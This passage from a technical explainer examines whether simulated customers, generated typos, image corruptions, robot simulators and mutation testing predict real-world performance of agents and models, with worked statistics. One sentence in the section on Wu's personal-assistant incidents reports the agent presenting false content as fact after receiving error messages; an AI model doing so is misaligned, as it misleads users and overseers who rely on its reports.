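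The two studies also had different setups. Seshadri and colleagues compared people with one simulator, GPT-4o, and the choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The agent in the other study, GPT-5.2, was much stronger and may handle vague or incomplete requests differently.

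The participants differed too. Seshadri and colleagues deliberately recruited many speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent did worse. Zhou and colleagues recruited from a general pool of US workers and used an automatic check to keep only conversations in which the person made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. This removes careless participants but may also remove behaviour common among real customers, in which case the true gap would be larger.

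For these reasons, a shop can't apply a correction from either study to its own simulator. It needs to run some of its own tasks with its own agent and a range of customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases.

### Paid participants and real customers

Both studies paid participants to play customers, so these participants are also substitutes for production users. Someone told to return an air purifier won't decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

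Chen took 374 of these conversations and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a simulator received the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). This is a substitution test for a single message, with everything before it held fixed.

The simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.09 of a stage for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 of a stage for those who didn't. Customers who didn't buy resisted in 25.1% of the real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones. One real customer wrote "Busy", but the simulated message in its place asked about the price.

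Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its messages became 0.19 of a stage too cool for buyers and were still 0.10 too keen for non-buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other, but this doesn't follow. Among customers with identical conversations so far, those who later buy will tend to write keener next messages, and the simulator gets no information that separates them from the rest. Even a perfect simulator would therefore seem too cool for buyers and too keen for non-buyers, and the two errors would cancel out over all customers. Weighted by the numbers of buyers and non-buyers, the instructed simulator's average error is about 0.02 of a stage, so it may have been nearly right. The original simulator's average error is about 0.31, which this effect can't explain.

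The shop can avoid the problem by grouping messages by something that came before them, such as the agent's last action. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the customer considering a purchase. An agent tested on this simulator would seem much better at pitching than it is. Chen's method may still understate the difference between simulated and real customers, because it only covers points where the real customer replied and can't measure how often customers stop answering.

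### Typing errors

Typing errors are easier to check because collections of real ones exist. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, generated typos using keyboard layouts, for example by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. People judged about two-thirds of English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about one-third when the typos ignored the keyboard layout.

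The researchers then added both kinds of generated error to the same test questions, along with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history that Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) had collected in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. The table shows how many maths problems a small Gemma 3 model solved, averaged over several languages.

| Errors per 100 words | Random errors | Keyboard-based errors | Real Wikipedia errors |
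|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 40 | 26.0% | 42.7% | 36.2% |
| 70 | 12.0% | 38.8% | 16.4% |

The keyboard-based errors had almost the same effect as the real ones at the lowest rate but were much too mild at the highest, although the people who found them natural had seen sentences at all three rates. A builder who checks a typo generator at one rate can't assume that it works at another. The real errors aren't a perfect standard, since the Wikipedia collection includes some words replaced by others with different meanings. The generator also never alters numbers, which makes its errors less harmful in maths problems, and it models physical keyboards, while many of the shop's customers type on phones.

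The lowest rate may not be the most relevant one. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages have nonstandard spellings, though this presumably includes deliberate abbreviations such as "u" for "you". Error rates also vary between people. According to *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026), robustness tests usually apply the same error rate to everyone and rarely model individual habits. If a few customers make most of the shop's typos, their messages will have far more errors than average, and this generator matched worst when errors were heavy.

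People also vary their questions in ways other than spelling. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), one system correctly answered 37.6% of the original questions in a test set, 23.0% when the questions had generated spelling errors, and 17.9% when they were replaced with human variations.

How noticeable an error is can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tested five kinds of Korean typing error, which together covered 96.2% of about 730,000 real errors. Deleted spaces are easy to see, but they lowered one model's accuracy on exam questions only from 47.2% to 46.9%. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and leaving out the last letter of a block produces another valid syllable. This error is hard to spot, but it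 lowered accuracy to 43.3%.

A test can include the right kinds of error in the wrong proportions. The average loss for that model is 3.1 points if all five kinds are weighted equally. It is about 2.3 points if they are weighted by their frequency among real keyboard errors, because deleted spaces are the most common kind and do almost no harm.

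## Checking whether test results carry over to real conditions

Test inputs can pass a check for resemblance to real data and still produce the wrong ranking of systems. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real bad-weather photographs. According to its documentation, this adjustment doesn't show whether the models that perform best on artificial snow also perform best on real snow. To find out, testers have to score many systems under both conditions and compare the results.

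Image recognition has the longest record of comparing test results with real conditions, because researchers can photograph real snow and also add artificial snow to clear photographs. They call the artificial versions *corruptions*.

### Scoring many systems twice

To run this check on typos, the shop could collect messages with real typos, have someone correct the spelling, and run its typo generator on the corrected text. Each task then has a clean version, one with generated typos and one with real typos, and every candidate agent attempts all three. The shop correlates the agents' success rates on the generated typos with their success rates on the real ones, with each agent as one data point. For tool faults, the real version can replay the delays and errors of a recorded outage.

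The precision of this correlation depends on the number of agents. With 10 agents, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86. With 30 agents, the range is still 0.17 to 0.73. Adding tasks makes each agent's score more precise but doesn't add data points to the correlation. A team choosing between two agents should skip the correlation and check whether the gap between their scores is about the same under generated and real typos.

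Perturbations can change how systems rank, so clean scores alone may not be enough to choose between them. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranked 11 driving models on clean images and under nine corruptions, and the order changed a lot under some of them. Under artificial snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order and 38 did not, which gives a Kendall correlation with the clean ranking of (38 − 17) / 55 = 0.38. One model rose from seventh to second and another fell from sixth to last. Under noise, the correlation was 0.85. The changes under snow matter to a buyer only if real snow causes the same ones.

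### Clean performance can produce the correlation by itself

Some systems are simply better than others, and they tend to do better on every test. Suppose that each agent's score on generated typos is its general ability plus an unrelated amount U, and its score on real typos is the same ability plus another unrelated amount V. Resistance to generated typos then reveals nothing about resistance to real ones. If U and V vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is still

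variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of U)

With a standard deviation of 10 points for ability and 5 points each for U and V, the correlation is 100 / 125 = 0.8. If the shop compares only agents of similar quality, so that ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation falls to 9 / 34, or about 0.26, even though the typo generator is equally useless in both cases.

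Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between image classifiers' accuracy on video frames and their accuracy on pictures with altered colours, but differences in clean accuracy probably inflated these figures. When Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) corrected for clean accuracy in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, the correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.5. They also used more carefully checked video data, which may explain part of the difference.

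Their correction is called *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(clean accuracy)

A *shift* is any change from the standard test conditions, and β is a system's expected accuracy under the shift, given its clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 models that had no special training for robustness. They first converted each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%.

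Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop has tested a dozen ordinary agents. Their success rate is 20 percentage points lower with generated typos than with clean text, and 12 points lower with real typos. The supplier of one agent then trains it on the output of the shop's typo generator, and another supplier offers a larger model.

| Agent | Clean text | Generated typos | Real typos | Effective robustness, generated | Effective robustness, real |
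|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 65% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on generated typos | 85% | 80% | 73% | +15 | 0 |
| Larger model | 91% | 71% | 79% | 0 | 0 |

The retrained agent gains 15 points on the synthetic test and nothing on real messages. If the shop chooses by the synthetic test, it buys this agent and misses the 6 points that the larger model would have gained with real customers. The shop could not have predicted this from the perfect correlation across the dozen ordinary agents. When it checks the correlation, it should therefore include any candidate agents whose suppliers may have trained on similar perturbations.

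Taori and colleagues report a similar real case. Strengthening the colours in test images lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 12 points, but lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on images with strengthened colours by only 1 point. On a test of small changes between video frames, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by 19 points and the specially trained one's by 18.

Effective robustness is useful for judging a test, but it can be misleading as a reason to buy a system. Several versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained to resist images deliberately altered to fool them. On one set of video frames, their effective robustness averaged 4.3 points, but they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the original ResNet-50 because the training had lowered their clean accuracy so much.

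### The early image studies

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. For seven natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures, they calculated how well a model's effective robustness to each corruption predicted its effective robustness to the shift. The table shows four of these shifts. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

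| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst of several similar frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

No corruption correlated highly with all seven natural shifts. JPEG compression was among the best predictors for similar video frames but almost useless for new photographs. Brightness was the best predictor for ImageNetV2, but training models on brightness changes did not significantly improve their results on it.

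Even the way testers store the images can affect the correlation. Effective robustness to Gaussian blur had a correlation of −0.07 with ObjectNet when the researchers blurred the images in memory, and 0.40 when they used published blurred images saved as JPEG files. The two versions also came from different code, so the file format may not be the only cause of the difference.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better choice of corruptions would predict more. They began by measuring how much 40 corruptions overlap, meaning how far training on one helps with another. For each pair, they compared three copies of a network, of which one had trained on clean images, one on corruption 1 and one on corruption 2. Let R be a copy's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The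 overlap is the average of two fractions, with negative results set to zero:

(R on 2 after training on 1 − R on 2 after clean training) / (R on 2 after training on 2 − R on 2 after clean training)

and the same fraction with 1 and 2 exchanged. Suppose that training on noise raises R on blurred images from 0.5 to 0.6, while training on blur raises it to 0.9. The first fraction is then 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the second is 0.35, noise and blur have an overlap of 0.3.

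A clustering program sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlaps. Most groups contained corruptions that look similar, such as blurs, lighting changes or colour distortions. To check the groups, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same group and 0.10 between those in different groups.

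They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and correlated the models' losses on these with their losses on five sets of natural images. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the correlation averaged 0.67 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.72 when they came from all six. Benchmarks with three corruptions from every group reached 0.75, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C, the standard set of 15 corruptions. Among benchmarks with 12 corruptions from all six groups, the average fell from 0.74 for an equal number from each group to 0.68 for the most uneven split.

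These gains are modest. A correlation of 0.75 from 21 models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89, and many of the 21 were versions of the same network. The shop can still use the idea when it averages its results. If it has eight kinds of rewording and one kind of timeout, it can average the eight first, then weight the two groups equally until it can weight them by their shares in production. Overlapping tests can also help with diagnosis. *CrowdCC* kept corruptions with similar results because they can arise at different stages between the camera and the model, and need different repairs.

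Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues found only 0.25 for the average over a larger set of corruptions. The main reason for the difference is probably that Laugros and colleagues correlated losses in accuracy without correcting for clean accuracy. Their models ranged from the small ResNet-18 to large networks trained on many extra images, though they considered the clean accuracies comparable. Stronger models tend to lose less accuracy on both tests. Clean accuracy also predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so nearly any test that stronger models do better on will seem to predict ImageNetV2 too. This may also explain why ImageNetV2 was the only natural set that ImageNet-C predicted clearly better than the new benchmarks did.

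Researchers often make models more robust by training them on altered images, and they leave the test corruptions out of the training to keep the test fair. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that leaving them out isn't enough to make the test fair. For example, a model that trains on images made of several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another gets better at handling motion blur, because the two look alike.

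One test used ten new corruptions that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. An ordinary model made errors on about 58% of the images in both this test and ImageNet-C. The table shows how far four training methods lowered that error rate, in percentage points.

| Training method | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
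| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and ImageNet-C contains several kinds of noise. Training with Patch Gaussian improved results on ImageNet-C almost as much as training with AugMix, but most of that improvement disappeared on the new corruptions. AugMix, which mixes many kinds of change, kept more than half of its improvement. Models whose robustness came mainly from something other than altered training images did about equally well on both tests, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

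Both tests were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how any of these methods would do on real images. But the shop in the earlier example can use the same approach to catch the retrained agent with little effort. It can write a second typo generator that works differently, keep it private, and see how much of an agent's advantage remains on the new typos.

### Street scenes in real weather

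*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) provides the closest comparison of corruptions with the conditions they imitate. It tests models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather, mostly in Germany. They include 26 combinations of network design and image-processing backbone, with designs dating from 2015 to 2023.

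For the synthetic test, Agnihotri and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at the third of five severity levels, because earlier work had found the lowest level too weak and the highest too strong. For the real test, they used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. They scored each model by how well its labelled areas overlapped the correct ones, then correlated the scores from the two tests.

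| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow looked unlike real snow to a human eye, but the models ranked in much the same order on both. Their order on artificial fog did not closely match their order on real fog. A frost pattern laid over the image gave a closer match, so a builder who matched tests to conditions by name would have chosen the worse test for fog. The result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

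Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores without correcting for clean performance, so their conclusion that nobody needs to photograph bad weather to compare models goes too far. In the invented example above, general ability alone produced a correlation of 0.8. A follow-up from the same group, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), finds some correlation between clean scores and worst-case scores under corruption, though on a different set of images. It also finds that models with transformer backbones resist corruptions better than those with older convolutional ones. Mixing the two types can raise a correlation in the same way as mixing strong and weak models.

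The weak correlations are therefore more informative than the strong ones. Differences in how well the models perform on clean data should raise all the correlations, so if the one for fog was still only 0.35, artificial fog is probably a poor substitute for real fog. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.35 is also compatible with no relation.

These results need not conflict with those of Taori and colleagues, because the raw correlation of 0.76 and the effective-robustness correlation of 0.25 measure different things. The raw correlation may be more relevant when choosing among models of very different quality, since the best model overall is often also the best in snow. Judging whether a robustness technique works requires the corrected, effective-robustness correlation.

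The studies also used different real conditions. ACDC contains images of the weather that several corruptions imitate, while ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain new photographs, unusual angles and unfamiliar backgrounds, which no blur or noise resembles. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results carry over when the model represents synthetic and real changes similarly, and that this may explain why earlier studies disagreed. The correlation also depends on which models are tested. Taori and colleagues included 86 models with robustness training, some of which were trained on the test corruptions themselves. Such models weaken the correlation, as the retrained agent did.

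### Robots in simulation and on hardware

Robot builders face the same problem because real trials are slow. A robot's *policy* is the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a simulator called SIMPLER and compared policies in it with the same policies on real robots, over about 1,500 trials. (They are not the team that studied GitHub failures.)

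They wanted to know whether the simulator put policies in the right order, and found fault with both of the usual measures. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation can swing widely when the policies are about equally good, and it penalises a simulator that gets the order right but the spacing wrong. A rank correlation treats a swap of two nearly equal policies as just as bad as a swap of a good one and a poor one. Their alternative, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), weights each mistake by its cost. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i:

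violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = average over all policies i of the largest violation(i, j)

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 78% and 50% of the time in real conditions. A simulator that swaps the ranks of the first two has violations of 0.02, 0.02 and 0, so its MMRV is about 0.013. A simulator that swaps the ranks of the last two has violations of 0, 0.28 and 0.28, so its MMRV is about 0.19. Both simulators' rankings have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ranking.

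MMRV can't exceed the gap in real success rate between the best and worst policies, so a low value means little when all the policies are about equally good. It also ignores how far the simulated success rates are from the real ones. A simulator that halved every success rate would score a perfect 0, and it would work for choosing a policy but not for forecasting how often one fails.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two other simulators with real hardware. Five policies attempted nine tabletop tasks under changes to the picture (blur or lighting), the wording of the instruction, the layout of the objects, and the objects themselves. The study also measured which changes did the most harm. For each policy, the sensitivity to a change is

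(success under the mildest change − success under this change) / (success under the mildest change − success under the worst change)

It runs from 0 for the least harmful change to 1 for the most harmful. The table gives averages over the five policies.

| | Picture | Wording | Layout | New objects | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 | | |
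| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |

A team using VLA-Arena to decide what to fix would start with layout, although new objects hurt performance more on the real robot. The averages also hide large differences between conditions. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the picture changed.

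With only five policies, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more on a single type of change about 12% of the time. Each real success rate comes from about 45 trials, so it could be off by around 15 percentage points. The study warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking of simulators. It also finds that simulators with more realistic sensitivities rank policies better, but that pattern is based on three simulators.

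*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported stronger agreement, with high correlations under each of five perturbations across nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real trials. However, it tested only three policies on seven tasks, so much of the correlation may come from some tasks being easier than others in both settings. Task difficulty, like general ability, can inflate a correlation, and a builder can check for this by comparing policies within each task.

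Training policies in the simulator also affects how well its results match real ones. After the five policies trained on a small number of demonstrations in REALM, the average rank correlation between its results and the real robot's rose from 0.70 to 0.88. With 20 demonstrations per task, the sensitivities matched the real ones less well than with no simulator training, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. A builder who tunes agents on a stress suite before testing them on it runs the same risk.

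The shop can calculate sensitivities for its own agents by comparing the harm from injected typos, timeouts and outdated documents with the harm from real ones. This works even with one agent, because each comparison is between conditions for the same agent, so its general ability cancels out. If timeouts do the most harm in the test suite but outdated documents do the most harm in real conversations, at least one of the two perturbations has the wrong form or severity.

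## Checking the suite against recorded production failures

A test suite can match production success rates on typos, timeouts and old documents and still lack the failures that cost the shop the most. To check for such gaps, the shop can look in the suite for each failure recorded in production. The share it finds is the suite's failure coverage.

### The matching procedure

The shop first freezes the suite by saving a dated copy and leaving out any test written later. It also saves the agent, the documents and the tool versions, because August's agent may pass a test that June's agent fails. It then collects the failures recorded during a *holdout period*, a stretch of production whose records nobody looked at while building the perturbation model. Someone who doesn't know the suite describes each failure in a few sentences and grades its severity. Reports with the same cause count as one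 failure, since otherwise one outage with 30 complaints could decide the result.

Before comparing failures with tests, the shop writes down what counts as a match. A matching test and failure should have the same trigger (the condition that set off the failure), the same mechanism (how that condition led the agent to do something wrong) and the same effect (what the customer or the shop suffered, and whether anybody could see it).

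Suppose the confirmation of a refund arrives late, and the agent repeats the call and silently refunds the customer twice. A test in which the order lookup times out doesn't match this failure, because the two share little besides the timeout. A test in which the confirmation arrives late but the agent correctly waits doesn't match either, because it reproduces the trigger but not the failure.

Two people then review all the failures separately, and a third settles their disagreements. The shop reports the failure coverage, the coverage of severe failures, and the perturbation types that matched no failures.

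### A worked example with 40 failures

Suppose that the holdout period has 40 failures, six of them severe, and the suite has 12 types of perturbation. Each reviewer finds 23 matches, and they agree on 20 of these. They also agree that 14 failures have no match, so they agree on 34 of the 40 failures (85%), and Cohen's kappa is 0.69. The third person accepts two of the six disputed matches, so the total is 22 and coverage is 22 / 40 = 55%. Coverage would have been 50% if the shop had counted only undisputed matches and 65% if it had counted every match that either reviewer found.

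The Wilson interval gives the uncertainty from having only 40 failures. With p = 0.55, n = 40 and z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

or about 40% to 69%. The suite therefore misses a substantial share of production failures, probably at least three in ten, which justifies working on it. But the shop can't conclude that the suite has become worse because coverage was 62% last quarter. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 380 failures.

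The shop doesn't need to change the suite because of the 22 matched failures. If it ran the suite before release, the tests exposed these failures, but they still reached customers. The shop should find out whether someone judged them too rare to matter, whether a fix was incomplete, or whether nobody read the results.

The other 18 need different repairs, depending on which part of the match is missing. The split in this table is invented too.

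| Why no test reproduced the failure | Failures | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No test contains the trigger | 8 | Add an axis |
| Tests contain the trigger, but at another step or without a second condition | 5 | Change the position or the combination |
| The agent fails in the test too, but the scorer passes it | 3 | Check the final state of the order or refund |
| The test environment can't create the trigger | 2 | Watch for the failure in production |

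The last two failures should stay in the denominator, even if counting them seems unfair. Gazzola and colleagues found that 78% of the failures that were hard to find before release depended on something in the user's surroundings, such as a plugin, a file or a network connection. A suite that can't supply such things can cover only a limited share of failures, and the shop should know roughly what that limit is.

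Only two of the six severe failures (33%, interval 10% to 70%) have a match. A suite that matched severe failures as often as other failures would still match two or fewer of the six about 24% of the time, so the shop can't conclude that its suite is especially weak on severe failures. It should still write tests for the four unmatched failures, because it already knows that each can happen and is expensive.

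Five of the 12 perturbation types matched none of the recorded failures, but this is weak grounds for deleting them. A type responsible for 5% of production failures has a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 40 failures. The shop should look up each of the five in its logs. If the condition is common in production and the agent handles it both there and in tests, a few regression tests are enough. If the agent handles it in production but fails in tests, the perturbation is probably too severe or has the wrong form. If the condition never appears in the logs, the shop can reduce its weight in the suite.

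### Artificial and real software faults

Software engineers have long used artificial faults in place of real ones, and have compared the two on a much larger scale than anyone has for agents. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small artificial fault, such as a deleted statement. Engineers assume that a test suite that catches more mutants will also catch more real faults.

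Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this assumption with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. They started from 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept those where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. Two researchers separately reviewed each fix to remove unrelated changes, and a third settled disagreements. For each fault, they added the test that exposes it to the developers' other tests. They counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if the added test also caught at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. 262 faults (73%) met this criterion.

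Some of these couplings are probably accidental, because a test that reaches new code can catch any mutants there, whether or not they are related to the real fault. The added test caught a new mutant 94% of the time when it ran code that no other test had run, but only 59% of the time when it ran no new code.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes a similar check on 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For each bug, the researchers mutated the lines that the fix later changed, then looked for a mutant that the tests missed before the fix but caught once the developer had added a test for the bug. About 70% of the bugs had such a mutant, so a developer who had seen it in time would have had a good chance of preventing the bug.

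Both studies examined why the remaining faults had no matching mutant. The Google figures come from a random sample of 50 of the 459 unmatched bugs.

| Reason for the missing match | Just and colleagues | Google |
|---|---|---|
| An existing rule for making mutants was too weak | 25 of 95 | 14 of 50 |
| A rule was missing | 7 of 95 | 13 of 50 |
| No general rule would produce such a fault | 63 of 95 | 23 of 50 |

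The faults in the bottom row make up about one in six of the real faults in the Java programs and one in seven at Google. Most of those in the Java programs involved a wrong algorithm. At Google, they included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in the specification. The shop would have the same problem if two of its returns policies contradicted each other and the agent followed the wrong one. No generator of typos or timeouts will produce that failure, so somebody has to write the test by hand.

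The location of the artificial faults seems to matter a great deal. The Google study produced almost 400,000 mutants, about 266 per bug, all on lines affected by the fix. Khanfir and colleagues injected 100 ordinary mutants per fault at random places, and these hardly ever included a coupled one. The studies used different programs, but location probably explains much of the gap. The number of attempts also matters, because a suite with 10,000 tests will match more failures than one with 100 even if its tests are no more realistic. The shop should therefore report the suite's size next to its coverage.

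Artificial faults (mutants) can be useful for comparisons even when many real faults have no match. Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 of the real faults, some suites caught the fault and others missed it. For 182 of these, the suites that caught the fault also caught significantly more mutants, even among mutants in code that both suites ran. By analogy, a suite with 55% failure coverage might still be good enough to choose between two agents. The shop would have to check that separately by comparing the agents' results under test and real conditions.

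In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella and Cotroneo (2013) asked which injected faults could plausibly survive until release. In more than 3.8 million experiments, they injected faults into the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL and into RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. They used the fault types that Durães and Madeira had derived from real patches. According to Natella's thesis, they ran 50 of the developers' own tests on each faulty version. If more than half of the tests failed, they classed the fault as unrepresentative, because the developers would have found it before release.

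By this standard, 15% of the faults in MySQL, 23% in PostgreSQL and 72% in RTEMS were unrepresentative. RTEMS is much smaller than the databases and its tests cover 96% of its code, so the tests miss few faults. A fault's location affected whether it was representative, but its type had no detectable effect. In the databases, faults tended to be easier to catch in functions that many others depend on. Natella estimated that using such features to choose where to inject faults would raise the representative share in RTEMS from 28% to 54%, with 61% fewer faults to test.

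The cutoff is generous because a fault that makes 20 of 50 tests fail counts as representative, even though a single failed test would alert a developer. More fundamentally, the experiments compared injected faults with tests, not with faults that reached users. An artificial fault can escape every test even if no programmer would make it.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If the shop's agent fails a certain test every time, somebody will probably fix the problem before release. The failures that reach customers are more likely to be intermittent or to need an unusual combination of conditions. A suite in which most failures are constant and obvious may have low failure coverage even if every condition in it is real.

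### Silent failures in one agent system

Wu's 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent also show that checks written for past failures can miss new ones. In each incident, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator showed that it was healthy.

By a rough estimate, people found 70% of these failures by reading the agent's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow news digest or a missing message. Wu made this reading a weekly half-hour routine, with no coding allowed, and reviewers kept finding more problems this way than the automatic checks did.

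Eight of the incidents came from missed operational steps or from diagnostic tools that failed to detect problems. For example, a new daily job passed its tests and was deployed but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. In another case, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for control messages. The software then made the agent answer every message with a code that it removed before delivery, so the user received nothing for 13 hours. In five more incidents, errors disappeared or lost the information about their cause before reaching a person. Four came from wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings or inputs. In another four, the agent presented false content as fact, usually after a language model had received error messages or unlabelled context. The last came from a quirk of the operating system.

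Partway through the study, Wu audited the first 15 incidents. For each, Wu examined whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught it, why they had not, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same class of failure.

| Result of the audit | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks could have prevented it | 0 of 15 |
| Earlier checks gave a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
| Nobody had ever thought to check the relevant condition | 12 of 15 |
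| Later checks would at least half block a recurrence | 13 of 15 (87%) |

Wu's record leaves out any failure that the checks prevented, so the zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems. The 12 incidents that involved a condition nobody had considered are more informative, and they suggest that the main problem was missing axes rather than badly written tests.

The 87% is a judgment about future recurrences and includes cases of partial protection. Some mistakes did recur. Two days after Wu fixed a missing import (a line that loads a piece of code) in one script, an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. When Wu wrote a program to search the whole codebase for a type of mistake, that type did not recur before the study ended, though that was only a few weeks later.

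These findings come from one system on one computer, and its operator, Wu, also classified the incidents. Wu was probably more attentive than most operators, which may have raised the share of failures found by reading. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are missing from the data. Wu explicitly doesn't claim that the frequencies apply to other systems. The contrast between old and new failures is more likely to apply elsewhere, because people can only write checks for failures they have thought of.

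### Using the same incidents twice

If the shop writes tests from its incident reports and then checks the suite against the same reports, coverage will be close to 100%, which shows only that it wrote the tests. Wu ran a check of this kind by sabotaging the system in 16 ways, of which ten replayed known incidents and six probed suspected blind spots. The system detected all 16, but only after Wu added checks for the ones it had missed at first. The exercise helped confirm that the checks worked, but it provides little evidence about whether the system would detect an unfamiliar failure.

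Khanfir and colleagues likewise gave their tool the bug report for the fault it was supposed to imitate. This is reasonable for a tool that recreates known faults, but its 36% success rate isn't an estimate of how often it would anticipate an unknown one.

A holdout period removes most of this circularity. Some can remain, because a cause that the shop first recorded in March may return in June. Suppose that 12 of the 40 failures in the example are repeats of this kind and the suite matches 11 of them. Its other 11 matches are among the 28 new failures, a rate of 39%, which is a better estimate than 55% of how well it will match failures with new causes. De Rosa and colleagues took a similar precaution before testing the language models that they had trained on old bugs. They compared the code and identifiers of the bug fixes in the test set with the training data, because a match in either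 would have meant that a model had been trained on the answer.

The shop can use each holdout period only once. After it reads the 40 failures and repairs the suite, it needs failures from a later period to check whether the repairs helped.

### Failures missing from the record

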